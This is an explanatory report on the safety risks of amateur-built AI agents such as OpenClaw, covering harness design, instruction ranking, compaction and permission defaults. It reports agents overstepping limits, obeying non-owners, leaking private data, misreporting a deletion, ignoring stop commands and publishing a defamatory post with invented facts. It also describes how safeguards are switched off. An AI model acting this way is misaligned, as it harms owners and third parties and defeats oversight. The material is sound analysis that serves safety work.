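# Safety Risks of Amateur-Built AI Agents That Run on Frontier Model APIs

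## What an amateur-built agent is and how it works

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can plan, use tools and act over many steps. A tool is any function the model can call to do something outside the conversation, such as running a command or sending an email. The companies that train the leading models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell their own agents. They also sell access to the models through an API, an interface that lets programs send text to a model and receive its output. Anyone with an account can use the API to build an agent. Hobbyists and small developers now do this, connecting Claude, GPT or Gemini to their own files, accounts and command lines. The best-known software for this is OpenClaw, an open-source program.

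OpenClaw is a harness, which is the software that assembles a model's prompt, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. The company that supplies the model through the API is the provider, and the person who sets up the agent is its owner. An owner needs little to begin. A freeCodeCamp tutorial lists an Anthropic API key, WhatsApp on a phone, a machine that stays on, a recent version of the free program Node.js and basic comfort with a command line.

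### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

AutoGPT, released in 2023, was among the first widely discussed programs to give a language model tools and a goal and let it work on its own. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) attributes the progress since then to models that take in more text at once and use tools better, which lets agents work longer with little help. The developer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. According to the United Nations University, it was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot after trademark pressure, and finally OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the project's server. On 15 February 2026, he announced that he was moving to OpenAI. The project was to go to an independent foundation, which had its own technical staff by August.

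Nobody has a reliable count of running OpenClaw agents. Most adoption figures count stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, put the total at 196,000 on 15 February. It passed 360,000 by May and stood at about 388,000 on 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Half of the August total had arrived within twelve weeks of the first code. But a star is only a one-click bookmark and does not show that the person installed the software, and many people who run OpenClaw will never have starred it. Steinberger's figure of more than 18,000 people, which The AI Corner quoted in August, covers only those who had reported an issue or proposed a code change. Internet scans find only installations that owners have left reachable from outside. Public interest has cooled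 since a peak in March, according to Franzen's *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (2026), published when the new version came out at the end of August.

### One request, step by step

Pirch and colleagues trace a single message, "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet," through an agent of this type. Suppose the owner sends it from WhatsApp. It arrives at the gateway, an always-running program that links the agent to messaging apps, tools and the model. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each machine has one gateway process, which holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and the other channels. The gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent, for instance against a list of approved accounts, and matches the message to a session, which is a conversation with its own history.

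The harness then builds the prompt. Pirch and colleagues write this step as a function:

*p* = *f*(*I*, *M*, *T*, *S*, *C*)

Here *p* is the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the owner's message. *I* is the agent's identity, *M* the stored memories relevant to the message, *T* the available tools, *S* the descriptions of installed add-ons and *C* the context of the session. In the weather example, *T* includes a weather service and a spreadsheet tool, and *M* includes the owner's location. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists the actual contents: a base text from the maintainers, followed by a few plain-text instruction files from the owner's machine. By default, the harness cuts these files off at 20,000 characters each and 60,000 in total. The base text includes a short passage on safety, but the page calls such passages "advisory, not enforcement".

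Next, the harness puts the system prompt and the owner's message into a list and sends the list to the provider's API. The model can only return output for the harness to interpret. To get a forecast, it outputs a structured request that names the weather tool and gives the arguments, such as a town and a range of dates. The harness checks the arguments against the tool's specification, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the longer list to the API. The model now has the forecast in its input and outputs a request to write a file. The harness writes the file and calls the API again. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the run reaches a maximum number of steps. A final reply goes back through the gateway to WhatsApp, and the harness saves a record of the run.

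So one sentence from the owner has led to at least three API calls and two actions. How much of this the owner sees depends on the messaging channel and the settings. Longer jobs can continue without the owner seeing them, and OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives a default time limit of 48 hours for a single attempt.

Much of the risk comes from this division of labour. The provider's model produces a request, and a program on the owner's computer, which can reach the owner's files and passwords, carries it out. The forecast, which came from somebody else's server, is also in the same list as the owner's instructions. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested, including OpenClaw, mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

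### Memory, skills and wake-ups

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the harness stores the agent's memory in files. OpenClaw has a long-term memory file, whose contents normally go into the prompt, and daily notes that the model can search when it needs them. The agent can edit these files and its instruction files. An agent's persistent state is all the files and memories it carries between sessions.

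Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from a research group at Northeastern University, describes agents that set up their own email. They installed and configured a program that connects to Proton Mail, started sending messages and wrote down the procedure for use after a restart. One agent, Mira, emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop, according to its introduction on the page, which either the agent or a collaborator wrote. Even if an owner configures an agent carefully on the first day, the agent may have done much of the configuration itself after a week.

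Skills are add-ons, often from strangers, that give an agent new instructions or code. Marketplaces offered more than a million of them by May 2026. OpenClaw puts only a short entry for each skill into the prompt, giving its name, a description and the location of the full text, and the model requests the rest when a task seems to need it. A skill generally describes how to reach a goal, and the model picks the tool calls during the run, so the same skill can lead to different actions with a different model or conversation. Pirch and colleagues say that people commonly mistake skills for small programs that do the same thing every time. An owner who reads a skill before installing it can predict only roughly what the agent will do. Some skills also include their own scripts.

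Scheduled wake-ups, which OpenClaw calls heartbeats, start the loop when nobody has sent a message. As of May 2026, the default interval was 30 minutes (48 wake-ups a day), or an hour for owners who signed in with an Anthropic login token, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. Each time, the harness sends the model a fixed instruction to read a checklist file, follow it and return a brief all-clear if nothing needs attention. If the owner never wrote a checklist, the wake-up still runs and the model's output determines what happens. Each wake-up is a full turn of the agent, in which the model can call tools, and by default the harness does not forward the resulting message to any chat app. An agent can therefore act without a request and without the owner learning of it until later.

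### Who controls which layer

Several parties, most of whom never deal with one another, each determine a part of what the agent does.

| Party | What it controls | Its part in the weather request |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model and the terms of access to it | The model that outputs "fetch the forecast" |
| Harness maintainers | The base prompt, the default settings and the code that runs tool calls | The code that fetches the forecast and writes the file |
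| Skill authors | Extra instructions, sometimes extra code | Perhaps a guide to laying out spreadsheets |
| Owner | Instruction files, permissions, connected accounts and the machine | The stored location and the folder that receives the file |
| Outside services | The content that comes back from websites, inboxes and other accounts | The text of the forecast |

The provider sees only part of what the agent does. It receives the text of every API call, including tool results. OpenClaw's prompt also names the operating system and the model, and has a section on the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach) if the owner has switched one on. But the provider cannot inspect the machine or independently check these statements, and it learns what an action did only if the result comes back in a later call. The provider is also replaceable. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*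 (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a common layer through which OpenClaw agents can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others, and the harness can select among them by cost, performance or availability.

The maintainers publish code that other people run. They include employees of the OpenClaw Foundation, an engineer at Red Hat and the head of a small company. Some of the code comes from people with no software background who used an agent to write a change for a specific problem and finished it with a maintainer's help. Other harnesses divide control similarly. Nous Research's Hermes also has a long-running gateway that connects it to more than 20 messaging platforms, according to the company's *Gateway Internals*.

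In a lab deployment, the company that trained the model also designs, tests and runs the agent product. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is an example. It runs the same loop as an amateur-built agent. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a cycle in which Claude evaluates a prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is done. The difference is that one company makes the choices around the loop. It can test the model and the harness together, choose default permissions with the model's known failures in mind, and notice when the same fault turns up among many customers. Pirch and colleagues left managed coding assistants out of their study because the assistants' environments, tools and privileges are more tightly controlled. But a professional team can still build an insecure agent. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues attacked two proprietary agent products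 in 2025 and found weaknesses similar to those of open-source ones (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026).

### What counts as an amateur build

An amateur-built agent is one that a hobbyist or small developer sets up, without a dedicated safety or security team, on a model they access through a provider. Whether an agent counts as amateur-built depends on who chose its instructions, permissions and machine, and on whether anyone with the right training is responsible for noticing when something goes wrong. An agent with a well-made harness can still be amateur-built. OpenClaw, for example, has maintainers who work on security, but they do not decide which inbox an owner connects. A security engineer who runs a private agent at home also has an amateur build, though probably a safer one than most.

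A developer can turn off Claude Code's approval steps, the points at which the harness stops until a person permits an action. This case is harder to classify. It remains a lab deployment because Anthropic still supplies both the model and the harness, but the developer now decides the permissions. If the agent then deletes the wrong folder, the accident is more like an OpenClaw accident than a fault in Anthropic's design. Anthropic also offers the loop as a component, the Agent SDK, which outsiders can embed in their own programs with their own choice of tools, permissions and cost limits. An agent that a hobbyist makes with the SDK is an amateur build, even though it contains Anthropic's code.

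An employee's private agent on a work laptop also counts as amateur-built, even if the employer has an excellent security team, because that team did not set up the agent and may not know it exists. The laptop still gives the agent a path to the employer's data. According to a February 2026 headline linked from Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026), Meta and other AI companies have restricted OpenClaw over security fears. Version 2.0 makes it harder to tell which agents are amateur builds, since it lets colleagues share an agent's sessions and lets administrators assign roles and approve requests for more privileges. An agent is no longer an amateur build if a company's security staff manage those roles, but it still is if three people at a start-up share a gateway that one of them installed.

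An owner who pays a company to host an agent may still be responsible for everything except the machine. The hosting firm E2B, for example, publishes instructions for starting an OpenClaw gateway in its cloud sandbox with the customer's own OpenAI key. One step turns on browser-interface settings that a code comment labels insecure. The sandbox keeps the agent off the owner's laptop but does not protect the accounts the owner connects, so this is still an amateur build on rented equipment. A host that also set the permissions and monitored the agents would be selling a commercial product. In February 2026, ai.com advertised roughly that, a hardened OpenClaw for people without technical skills, but Willison noted that visitors could only reserve a name at the time.

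A hobby agent on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, falls outside the definition if the owner runs the model at home, because there is no provider. It is still a useful comparison because it has the same harness, skills and carelessly granted permissions, and no provider's policy can remove a danger that persists there. In practice, an agent may use both a provider's model and a local one. To save money, OpenClaw's documentation suggests using a cheaper model for wake-ups, such as a small Llama model that runs through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. An owner who follows that advice may use Claude for attended turns, while the unattended ones, which arguably most need watching, never reach Anthropic.

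A criminal's agent can be technically identical to an amateur's, including the harness and the use of an API key. If no security team supports it, it also counts as amateur-built, because the definition does not mention intent. But most remedies for careless building do not apply to it. Safer defaults and clearer warnings help an owner who wants to avoid harm, but a criminal will turn them off. The remaining remedy is for the provider to detect the misuse and close the account.

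## How amateur agents are instructed, and whose orders they follow

The owner of an amateur-built agent instructs it almost entirely in ordinary language, either in files on their machine or in chat messages. The model receives these instructions mixed with text from other people, and the agent's behavior depends partly on which text the model treats as orders.

### Instruction files

OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions in a folder of plain-text files, and its documentation describes what each file is for. AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions. SOUL.md describes the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, USER.md describes the owner, and TOOLS.md has notes on the tools. MEMORY.md is the long-term memory, and HEARTBEAT.md is the checklist for scheduled wake-ups. When an agent first starts, the owner provides a name, a personality and some basic facts in a setup conversation, and the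 answers go into these files.

The harness normally puts the files into the prompt on every turn, so an owner can change the agent's behaviour by editing a sentence and saving the file. The choice of file matters because the model does not always receive every file in full. According to OpenClaw, a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) receives only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, so it does not get a rule such as "never email my clients" if the owner wrote it in SOUL.md. When OpenClaw runs on OpenAI's Codex software, the model usually gets a short note about MEMORY.md and has to request the contents. If a file is over the size limit, the harness cuts part of it, which may include a rule.

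The agent can also edit these files, and OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites it to. As a result, an owner may lose track of who wrote which line.

OpenClaw's maintainers do some of the prompt work that a product team does in a lab deployment. They supply extra prompt text for GPT-5 models, and an automatic check alerts them when stored sample prompts change. The check only compares wording, so it cannot show how a model will respond. It also does not cover an owner's files. Owners test those files themselves, usually by running the agent on real work.

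### How models rank instructions

Providers train their models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. OpenAI sets out its scheme in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. The top levels, "root" and "system", contain hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, such as the one against helping someone build a bomb. The lower levels contain defaults that people can change. For example, if a user asks for a roast, the model should generally provide one despite a lower-level policy against abuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the defaults are meant to let users and developers customise the model as far as is safe.

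Anthropic uses a similar order but relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's new constitution* names three "principals" for Claude to help: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. Claude is meant to trust them in roughly that order, from most to least. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists a few things that Claude should never do, but most of the document describes considerations to weigh, because Anthropic wants Claude to cope with situations that no rule covers.

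An amateur who pays for the API gets a model with this training. But both schemes fit products where a business writes the instructions and a customer types the requests, and in an amateur build the owner does both. The agent's additions to the instruction files also go into the system prompt, so a note it saved after talking to a stranger can reach the model in the same position as the owner's rules.

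The model also cannot independently identify the owner. It receives a name and perhaps an account number that the harness has attached to a message. Training can teach it to give an owner's instructions priority over a stranger's, but it still has to infer from text which of them is writing.

### The "Agents of Chaos" study

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, examined what happens when many people can write to the same agents. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents and tried to make them fail. Two agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The other four, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

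Each agent had its own virtual machine, separate from personal computers. It could run any shell command, install software, edit its own instructions and use email and Discord, a group-chat service. Some agents also had administrator rights. The team first told the agents researchers' names and instructed them to send greetings, then let the researchers try whatever they liked.

This setup went against OpenClaw's security advice. OpenClaw is meant for one owner, and its maintainers advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent through a channel such as Discord. The team also removed default restrictions on tools and commands. The results are relevant to careless amateur use, because an owner who adds an agent to a busy group chat also gives untrusted people direct access to it. They are less relevant to an agent that only its owner can message.

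The study presents eleven main case studies, the last of which took place after the two weeks had ended.

| Case | Agents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Email reset | Ash | Wiped its own email setup to protect a non-owner's secret |
| 2. Requests from non-owners | Doug, Mira, Ash | Ran commands and handed over email records |
| 3. Private data | Jarvis | Disclosed emails containing a Social Security number and bank details |
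| 4. Loops | Ash, Flux | Messaged each other for about an hour; Ash also started two scripts with no end |
| 5. Full storage | Doug, Mira | Kept growing files for a non-owner, whose large attachments then overwhelmed the mail server |
| 6. Provider's influence | Quinn | Replies on politically sensitive subjects broke off with an "unknown error" |
| 7. Pressure through guilt | Ash | Deleted memories and agreed to leave the server |
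| 8. False identity | Ash | Accepted a copied display name and deleted its files |
| 9. Cooperation | Doug, Mira | One agent taught the other to download research papers |
| 10. Shared "constitution" | Ash | Followed orders that a non-owner had put in a linked document |
| 11. Defamation | Ash | Emailed a made-up accusation to its contacts |

In the first case, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, then revealed in a public channel that a secret existed. The researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, Ash looked for other ways and offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, then confirmed when Ash asked her to. Ash erased its local email setup and lost access to its mail. It reported the secret deleted,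 but the password email was still in the mailbox on Proton's website. Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

Ash asked for confirmation before a destructive step, as many owners would want an agent to do. But it asked the person who had requested the step, and that person had no authority over the account. An instruction to "confirm before doing anything drastic" would not have helped unless it also named who could confirm.

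Another researcher needed no technical skill to get Ash to hand over other people's email. One of his own messages had gone missing, so he complained, accused Ash of breaching privacy and said that time was short. He then asked for a table of every email since the previous day, saying it would be faster to filter a list. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash supplied nine that had nothing to do with him.

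The Claude agents also obeyed non-owners, though not consistently. Doug and Mira listed files, moved data and ran other commands for a researcher without their owner's involvement. But when she once asked both to move a file, Mira did and Doug refused, although they ran on the same model. Doug also refused someone's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address while doing so.

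The false-identity case shows that an agent can mistake someone else for its owner. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash checked the account number, which does not change with the name, and refused to accept the researcher as its owner. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There, Ash accepted the name and deleted its memory and instruction files on request. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not necessarily on other services.

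The agents did give the real owner priority when he intervened. In the case of pressure through guilt, Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave the server, but it changed course as soon as its owner told it to stay. However, the owner was absent from the conversation for much of the study.

Five further cases describe attacks that did not work as the researchers had expected. For instance, Ash refused to forge an email's sender, and Jarvis would not alter stored emails directly. Shapira and colleagues did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and several people tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. They wanted to show that agents can fail in these ways, which one example is enough to do, and did not estimate how often it happens. The study is also not a fair comparison of the two models. Ash appears in seven of the eleven cases, but that may be because it attracted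 more of the researchers' attention.

### Goals, rules and limits

Owners tend to confuse three kinds of control. A goal is the result they want, such as a tidy inbox. A rule is a sentence in the prompt, such as "ask me before you delete anything", which the model has to interpret and follow each time it acts. A limit is a restriction in software, such as a mail connection that can read messages but not delete them, and it works whatever the model outputs.

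OpenClaw's agent can use a tool to change its own settings, but a limit in the tool's code stops it from changing which commands need approval. The safety passage in OpenClaw's prompt is only a rule, and an owner can switch it off. OpenClaw advises owners to enforce anything important through tool restrictions, approval steps, sandboxing and lists of permitted senders.

A rule can fail because it doesn't specify when the agent should stop. "Agents of Chaos" describes an agent that was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering the same messages because they still seemed to need a reply. The researchers asked it to devise a way of tracking its replies, and after several days they got the instruction to work by restricting the agent to unread mail.

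Ash's two endless scripts came from a similar gap. A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor whether the file was out of date. Ash started one program to update the file and another to monitor it, reported that the setup was complete and left both running. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly described the wasted resources but did not shut down the two programs.

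When rules are vague, the model has to decide what counts as a breach. Jarvis declined to give a non-owner "the SSN in the email", but disclosed the number when the person asked for the email's contents. It reacted to how sensitive the request sounded, not to the information it would reveal. Jarvis might have done the same if its owner had written "protect my private data".

### The matplotlib case

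Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month, according to his site, The Shamblog. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a small performance improvement to the project, and Shambaugh closed it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts.

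The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and published an account of the setup and the text of SOUL.md. Shambaugh reproduced both in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source projects, submit the fixes, and blog frequently about its work. The blog let the owner follow along without receiving messages.

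SOUL.md began by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It encouraged strong opinions and free speech, and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". The section headed "The Only Real Rule" read, "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

The file had no instructions for handling a maintainer's rejection of a contribution, though rejection is routine in open-source work. It did not tell the agent to avoid writing about named people or to get approval before publishing. The rule against being an asshole arguably covered the attack, but several other lines encouraged a fight. The owner also discouraged the agent from asking for guidance. When it reported a comment on its work, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After complaints about the post, the owner told it to "act more professional".

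The owner ran the agent in a sandbox with its own accounts, which protected the owner's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh. The owner also switched among models from several companies, so no one can trace the attack to a particular provider's training from what the owner disclosed.

It is also unclear who wrote the most combative lines. Parts of the file have spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like model output. The owner did not know when "Don't stand down" and the free-speech line had appeared or changed. The agent had permission to edit the file and had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The lines were part of the agent's standing instructions regardless of who wrote them.

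The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently with a "not" missing. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The timing supports the first explanation, since the code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the research and writing seemed too quick for a person. But the owner could send messages throughout that time and left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh, the target of the post, had no activity logs beyond what was public on GitHub, so his percentages are informed guesses.

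### Rules that drop out of long conversations

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a session nears this limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones. This process, called compaction, is on by default, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*.

VelvetShark, in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, explains how this can remove a rule. VelvetShark, who helps maintain OpenClaw, says that before compaction the harness tries to run a silent extra turn in which the model saves important notes to files. That turn starts when the conversation reaches a threshold:

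*F* = *W* − *R* − *S*

Here *F* is the threshold, *W* the size of the context window, *R* the space held in reserve and *S* an extra margin. With a window of 200,000 tokens and the default reserve and margin, *F* is 200,000 − 20,000 − 4,000, or 176,000 tokens. If a tool returns a very large result, the session can jump from below 176,000 to above 200,000 in one step. The provider's API then rejects the request, and the harness compresses the conversation without saving any notes first. VelvetShark recommends doubling the reserve, which lowers the threshold to 156,000. Even then, the model may not save the rule that matters.

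The harness keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens word for word and replaces older text with a summary, which keeps file paths and identifiers but can lose conditions and details. So an agent may still have the list of items it was working on after losing the instruction to leave them alone. Rules typed at the start of a session are most at risk of being lost because they are the oldest. The harness restores rules in AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md by reloading those files from disk.

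Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described an accident with her OpenClaw agent in posts on 23 February 2026, which Willison reproduced. She had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest "what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway. She said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction.

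Yue's instruction was clear, and the same workflow had succeeded for weeks on a small test inbox. But the instruction was not saved in a permanent file, and no limit on the mail connection enforced it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she told another user she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find before the accident, and had not worked out whether she had missed one. A leftover instruction of that kind would have stayed in the prompt after her own request had gone.

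Later accounts changed some of the details. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that the agent deleted the whole inbox and that the lost instruction was "Do not delete any emails." But Yue's instruction allowed deletions she had approved, and the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The evidence comes from Yue's posts and screenshots. TechCrunch could not independently verify the details, according to AIChief's *Meta AI researcher's inbox overrun by rogue agent*.

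When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Although the reply seems to contradict her explanation, it is poor evidence either way, because her question had just repeated the instruction. The model could have given the same answer whether or not the original was still in its context.

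Compaction also does not explain why the agent kept going. Yue's screenshots show the agent still running commands as she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. These were the newest messages in the conversation, which compaction is supposed to keep. Either the harness did not pass them to the model in time, or the model received them and carried on. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini and killed the processes. The agent afterwards saved a rule in its memory to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing it. The harness can reload that rule after the next compaction, but the rule will prevent a deletion only if the model follows it.

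## What the agent is permitted to do

An agent's permissions are the actions that the software around it will carry out, whatever its owner has asked for. Summer Yue asked her agent only for suggestions about her inbox, but she left its mail connection able to delete messages.

According to Anthropic, the Claude Code program enforces permission rules regardless of the prompt. OpenClaw, OpenAI's Codex and another harness called Goose also check permissions in ordinary code. OpenClaw and the lab agents therefore offer similar kinds of control. They differ more in their default settings.

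### Least privilege on a personal computer

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that sorts email into folders needs permission to read and move messages, but not to send them or open the owner's tax records.

One way to apply the rule is to give the agent a narrowly scoped credential. A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof that a request is legitimate. Many services can issue one that covers only certain actions, such as reading a calendar without changing it. If the agent holds only that credential, the service should refuse any other action, whatever the model outputs.

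An agent on a personal computer tends to start with broad access. Operating systems generally give a program the rights of the account that launched it, so when an owner starts OpenClaw from their everyday account, the agent's commands can usually open any file the owner can. If the agent uses a browser where the owner is logged in, websites treat its clicks as the owner's. Saved passwords extend its access further. OpenClaw stored credentials such as API keys in unencrypted text, according to Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy*, so any other process on the computer could read them.

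Narrowing this access takes effort, and sometimes the necessary setting doesn't exist. In May 2026, the Openclaw Newsletter listed a request for a way to keep tools out of particular folders. At the time, an owner could block a whole tool but could not let the agent read all but a few files. The owner could instead run the agent from a separate user account or on a spare machine, but that takes more setup.

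An agent also accumulates access as its owner gives it new jobs. An assistant that handles email, the calendar and restaurant bookings is convenient because it can combine them, but it has access to the email even while booking a table. Least privilege would call for separate agents, or at least separate credentials for each job.

### Sandboxes, approval steps and dry runs

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the program's sandbox as of May 2026. If the owner switched it on, the harness normally ran tools inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files, while the gateway stayed outside. By default, the container had no network connection and used a separate working folder. The owner could sandbox every session or only some, such as group chats, and leave the main conversation running directly on the computer.

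These restrictions got in the way of ordinary work. Without a network connection, the agent couldn't download software, and the standard container lacked Node.js, which some skills needed. Owners could connect the container to the network, share folders with it or let certain tools run outside it, but each exception restored some of the access the sandbox removed. OpenClaw described the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary" but said it materially limited access to files and processes.

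A sandbox mainly protects the owner's computer, as the MJ Rathbun case showed. An agent in a container can still send an email or cancel a booking if it has a network connection and the right password.

An approval step works only if the request goes to the right person and that person understands it. Ash, for example, requested approval from the wrong person before resetting its email. Even the real owner may approve a request without reading it, especially when prompts are frequent. Many are requests to run shell commands, which an owner without programming experience may be unable to judge.

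In a dry run, a program reports what it would do without doing it. Some command-line tools have this built in. As of May 2026, OpenClaw had a dry run for clearing out old sessions but not for an automatic repair option, according to the Openclaw Newsletter. Claude Code has something close to a dry run, called plan mode, in which Claude can read files and run shell commands to explore before writing a plan. It normally cannot edit the user's source files until the user approves the plan, but the shell commands it runs while exploring can have side effects.

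### Default permissions in OpenClaw and lab agents

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes two settings that control commands on the owner's computer. The "security" setting determines which commands may run, and its default, "full", allows all of them. The "ask" setting determines when the harness requests approval, and it is "off" by default. OpenClaw calls this combination YOLO mode. As of November 2026, a new OpenClaw agent could therefore run any command available to the owner's account without asking for approval.

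Claude Code starts with more restrictions. It used to begin in Manual mode, which asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. According to Anthropic, recent versions begin interactive sessions in auto mode instead, where a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier is usually another Claude model.

| | OpenClaw | Claude Code, interactive session |
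|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | All run without approval | Read-only commands run; the classifier reviews most others |
| Files | Commands can reach whatever the owner's account can | Edits in the working folder mostly run; the first read elsewhere by a file tool needs the user's answer |
| Network | The computer's own connection | Requests that only read are allowed; the classifier judges others |
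| Sandbox | Off (as of May 2026) | Separate from the permission mode; sandboxed commands start without network access |
| When a person is asked | Only if the owner changes the settings | For certain actions, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |

The classifier has a long list of actions to block, including downloading code and running it immediately, deleting cloud files in bulk, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the specific action. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't permit Claude to overwrite the history of a particular code branch, because the user hasn't named the branch.

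If the user writes "don't push", the classifier also blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But it finds this instruction by re-reading the conversation before each action, so compaction can remove the instruction. A Claude Code user could therefore lose a typed instruction the way Yue believed she had lost hers, although the classifier's other rules would still apply. Anthropic recommends that users who need a guarantee set a deny rule, which the program stores and enforces. It also warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

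OpenClaw has its own "auto" setting, which the owner has to choose. *Permission modes* recommends it for coding agents. Commands on an approved list run immediately. An automatic reviewer checks most of the others and can allow a command once if the risk is low or medium, refuse it with a reason, or pass it to a person. On the gateway, three refusals in a row also bring in a person.

Under the same setting, Codex running inside OpenClaw can typically write within its workspace, and its requests for further access go to an automatic reviewer. OpenClaw applies these settings even if the owner previously configured Codex to run without a sandbox or approvals.

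Amateurs who build with Anthropic's Agent SDK start with stricter defaults than OpenClaw owners. Recent versions of the SDK start in Manual mode and deny any call that needs approval unless the developer has written a rule or code to approve it. The agent may do too little at first, so the developer has to decide what else to allow, while an OpenClaw owner has to decide what to restrict, perhaps without having seen anything go wrong. Independent harnesses can also have stricter defaults than OpenClaw's. The one from Docker, the container software company, lets read-only tools run by default and requires approval for everything else.

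There is a practical case for OpenClaw's choice. Its agents often run while the owner is asleep or away from the computer, and if OpenClaw needs approval and cannot reach anyone, it normally refuses the command. A strict default would therefore break many scheduled tasks, and new owners might think the software didn't work. But nobody is present during these runs to notice a mistake.

Command permissions are poorly suited to controlling payments. OpenClaw's approved list matches programs and their arguments, so it has no separate category for spending money. If the agent is logged in to a shop with a saved card, a purchase may look like any other web request. An owner who wants a firm spending limit can set it outside the agent, such as with a prepaid card.

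### How users turn the safeguards off

Claude Code users can skip most of its checks by starting it with the "--dangerously-skip-permissions" option. Tool calls then run without prompts or the classifier. Deny rules still apply, and some dangerous deletion commands still trigger a prompt, although the user can turn that off too. A project's settings files cannot switch this mode on, so opening a stranger's project cannot remove the checks.

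A user can also loosen the controls while answering a permission prompt. In Manual mode, a request to run a command may include an option to approve it and switch the session to auto mode. Similarly, pressing A at a confirmation prompt in Docker's harness lets nearly everything run from then on. People see these options when a prompt has just interrupted them, which is a poor time to decide about every later action.

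If an OpenClaw owner chooses "always allow" for a command, current versions save the approval only for that exact command in the folder where the owner approved it. The August 2026 version deactivated earlier approvals, which were not tied to a folder.

Claude Code can also run inside OpenClaw, where OpenClaw's command policy takes priority. If that policy is YOLO mode, commands run without approval even though OpenClaw starts Claude Code in its normal permission mode. An owner who knows Claude Code from work may not expect this.

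### The Australian gym case

In April 2026, Andrew Bird of Melbourne was using an OpenClaw agent to book popular gym classes. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had already handled his email, calendar and restaurant bookings, according to *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, SigmaLive's reprint of a BBC report. Australia's ABC News reported the case on 10 August.

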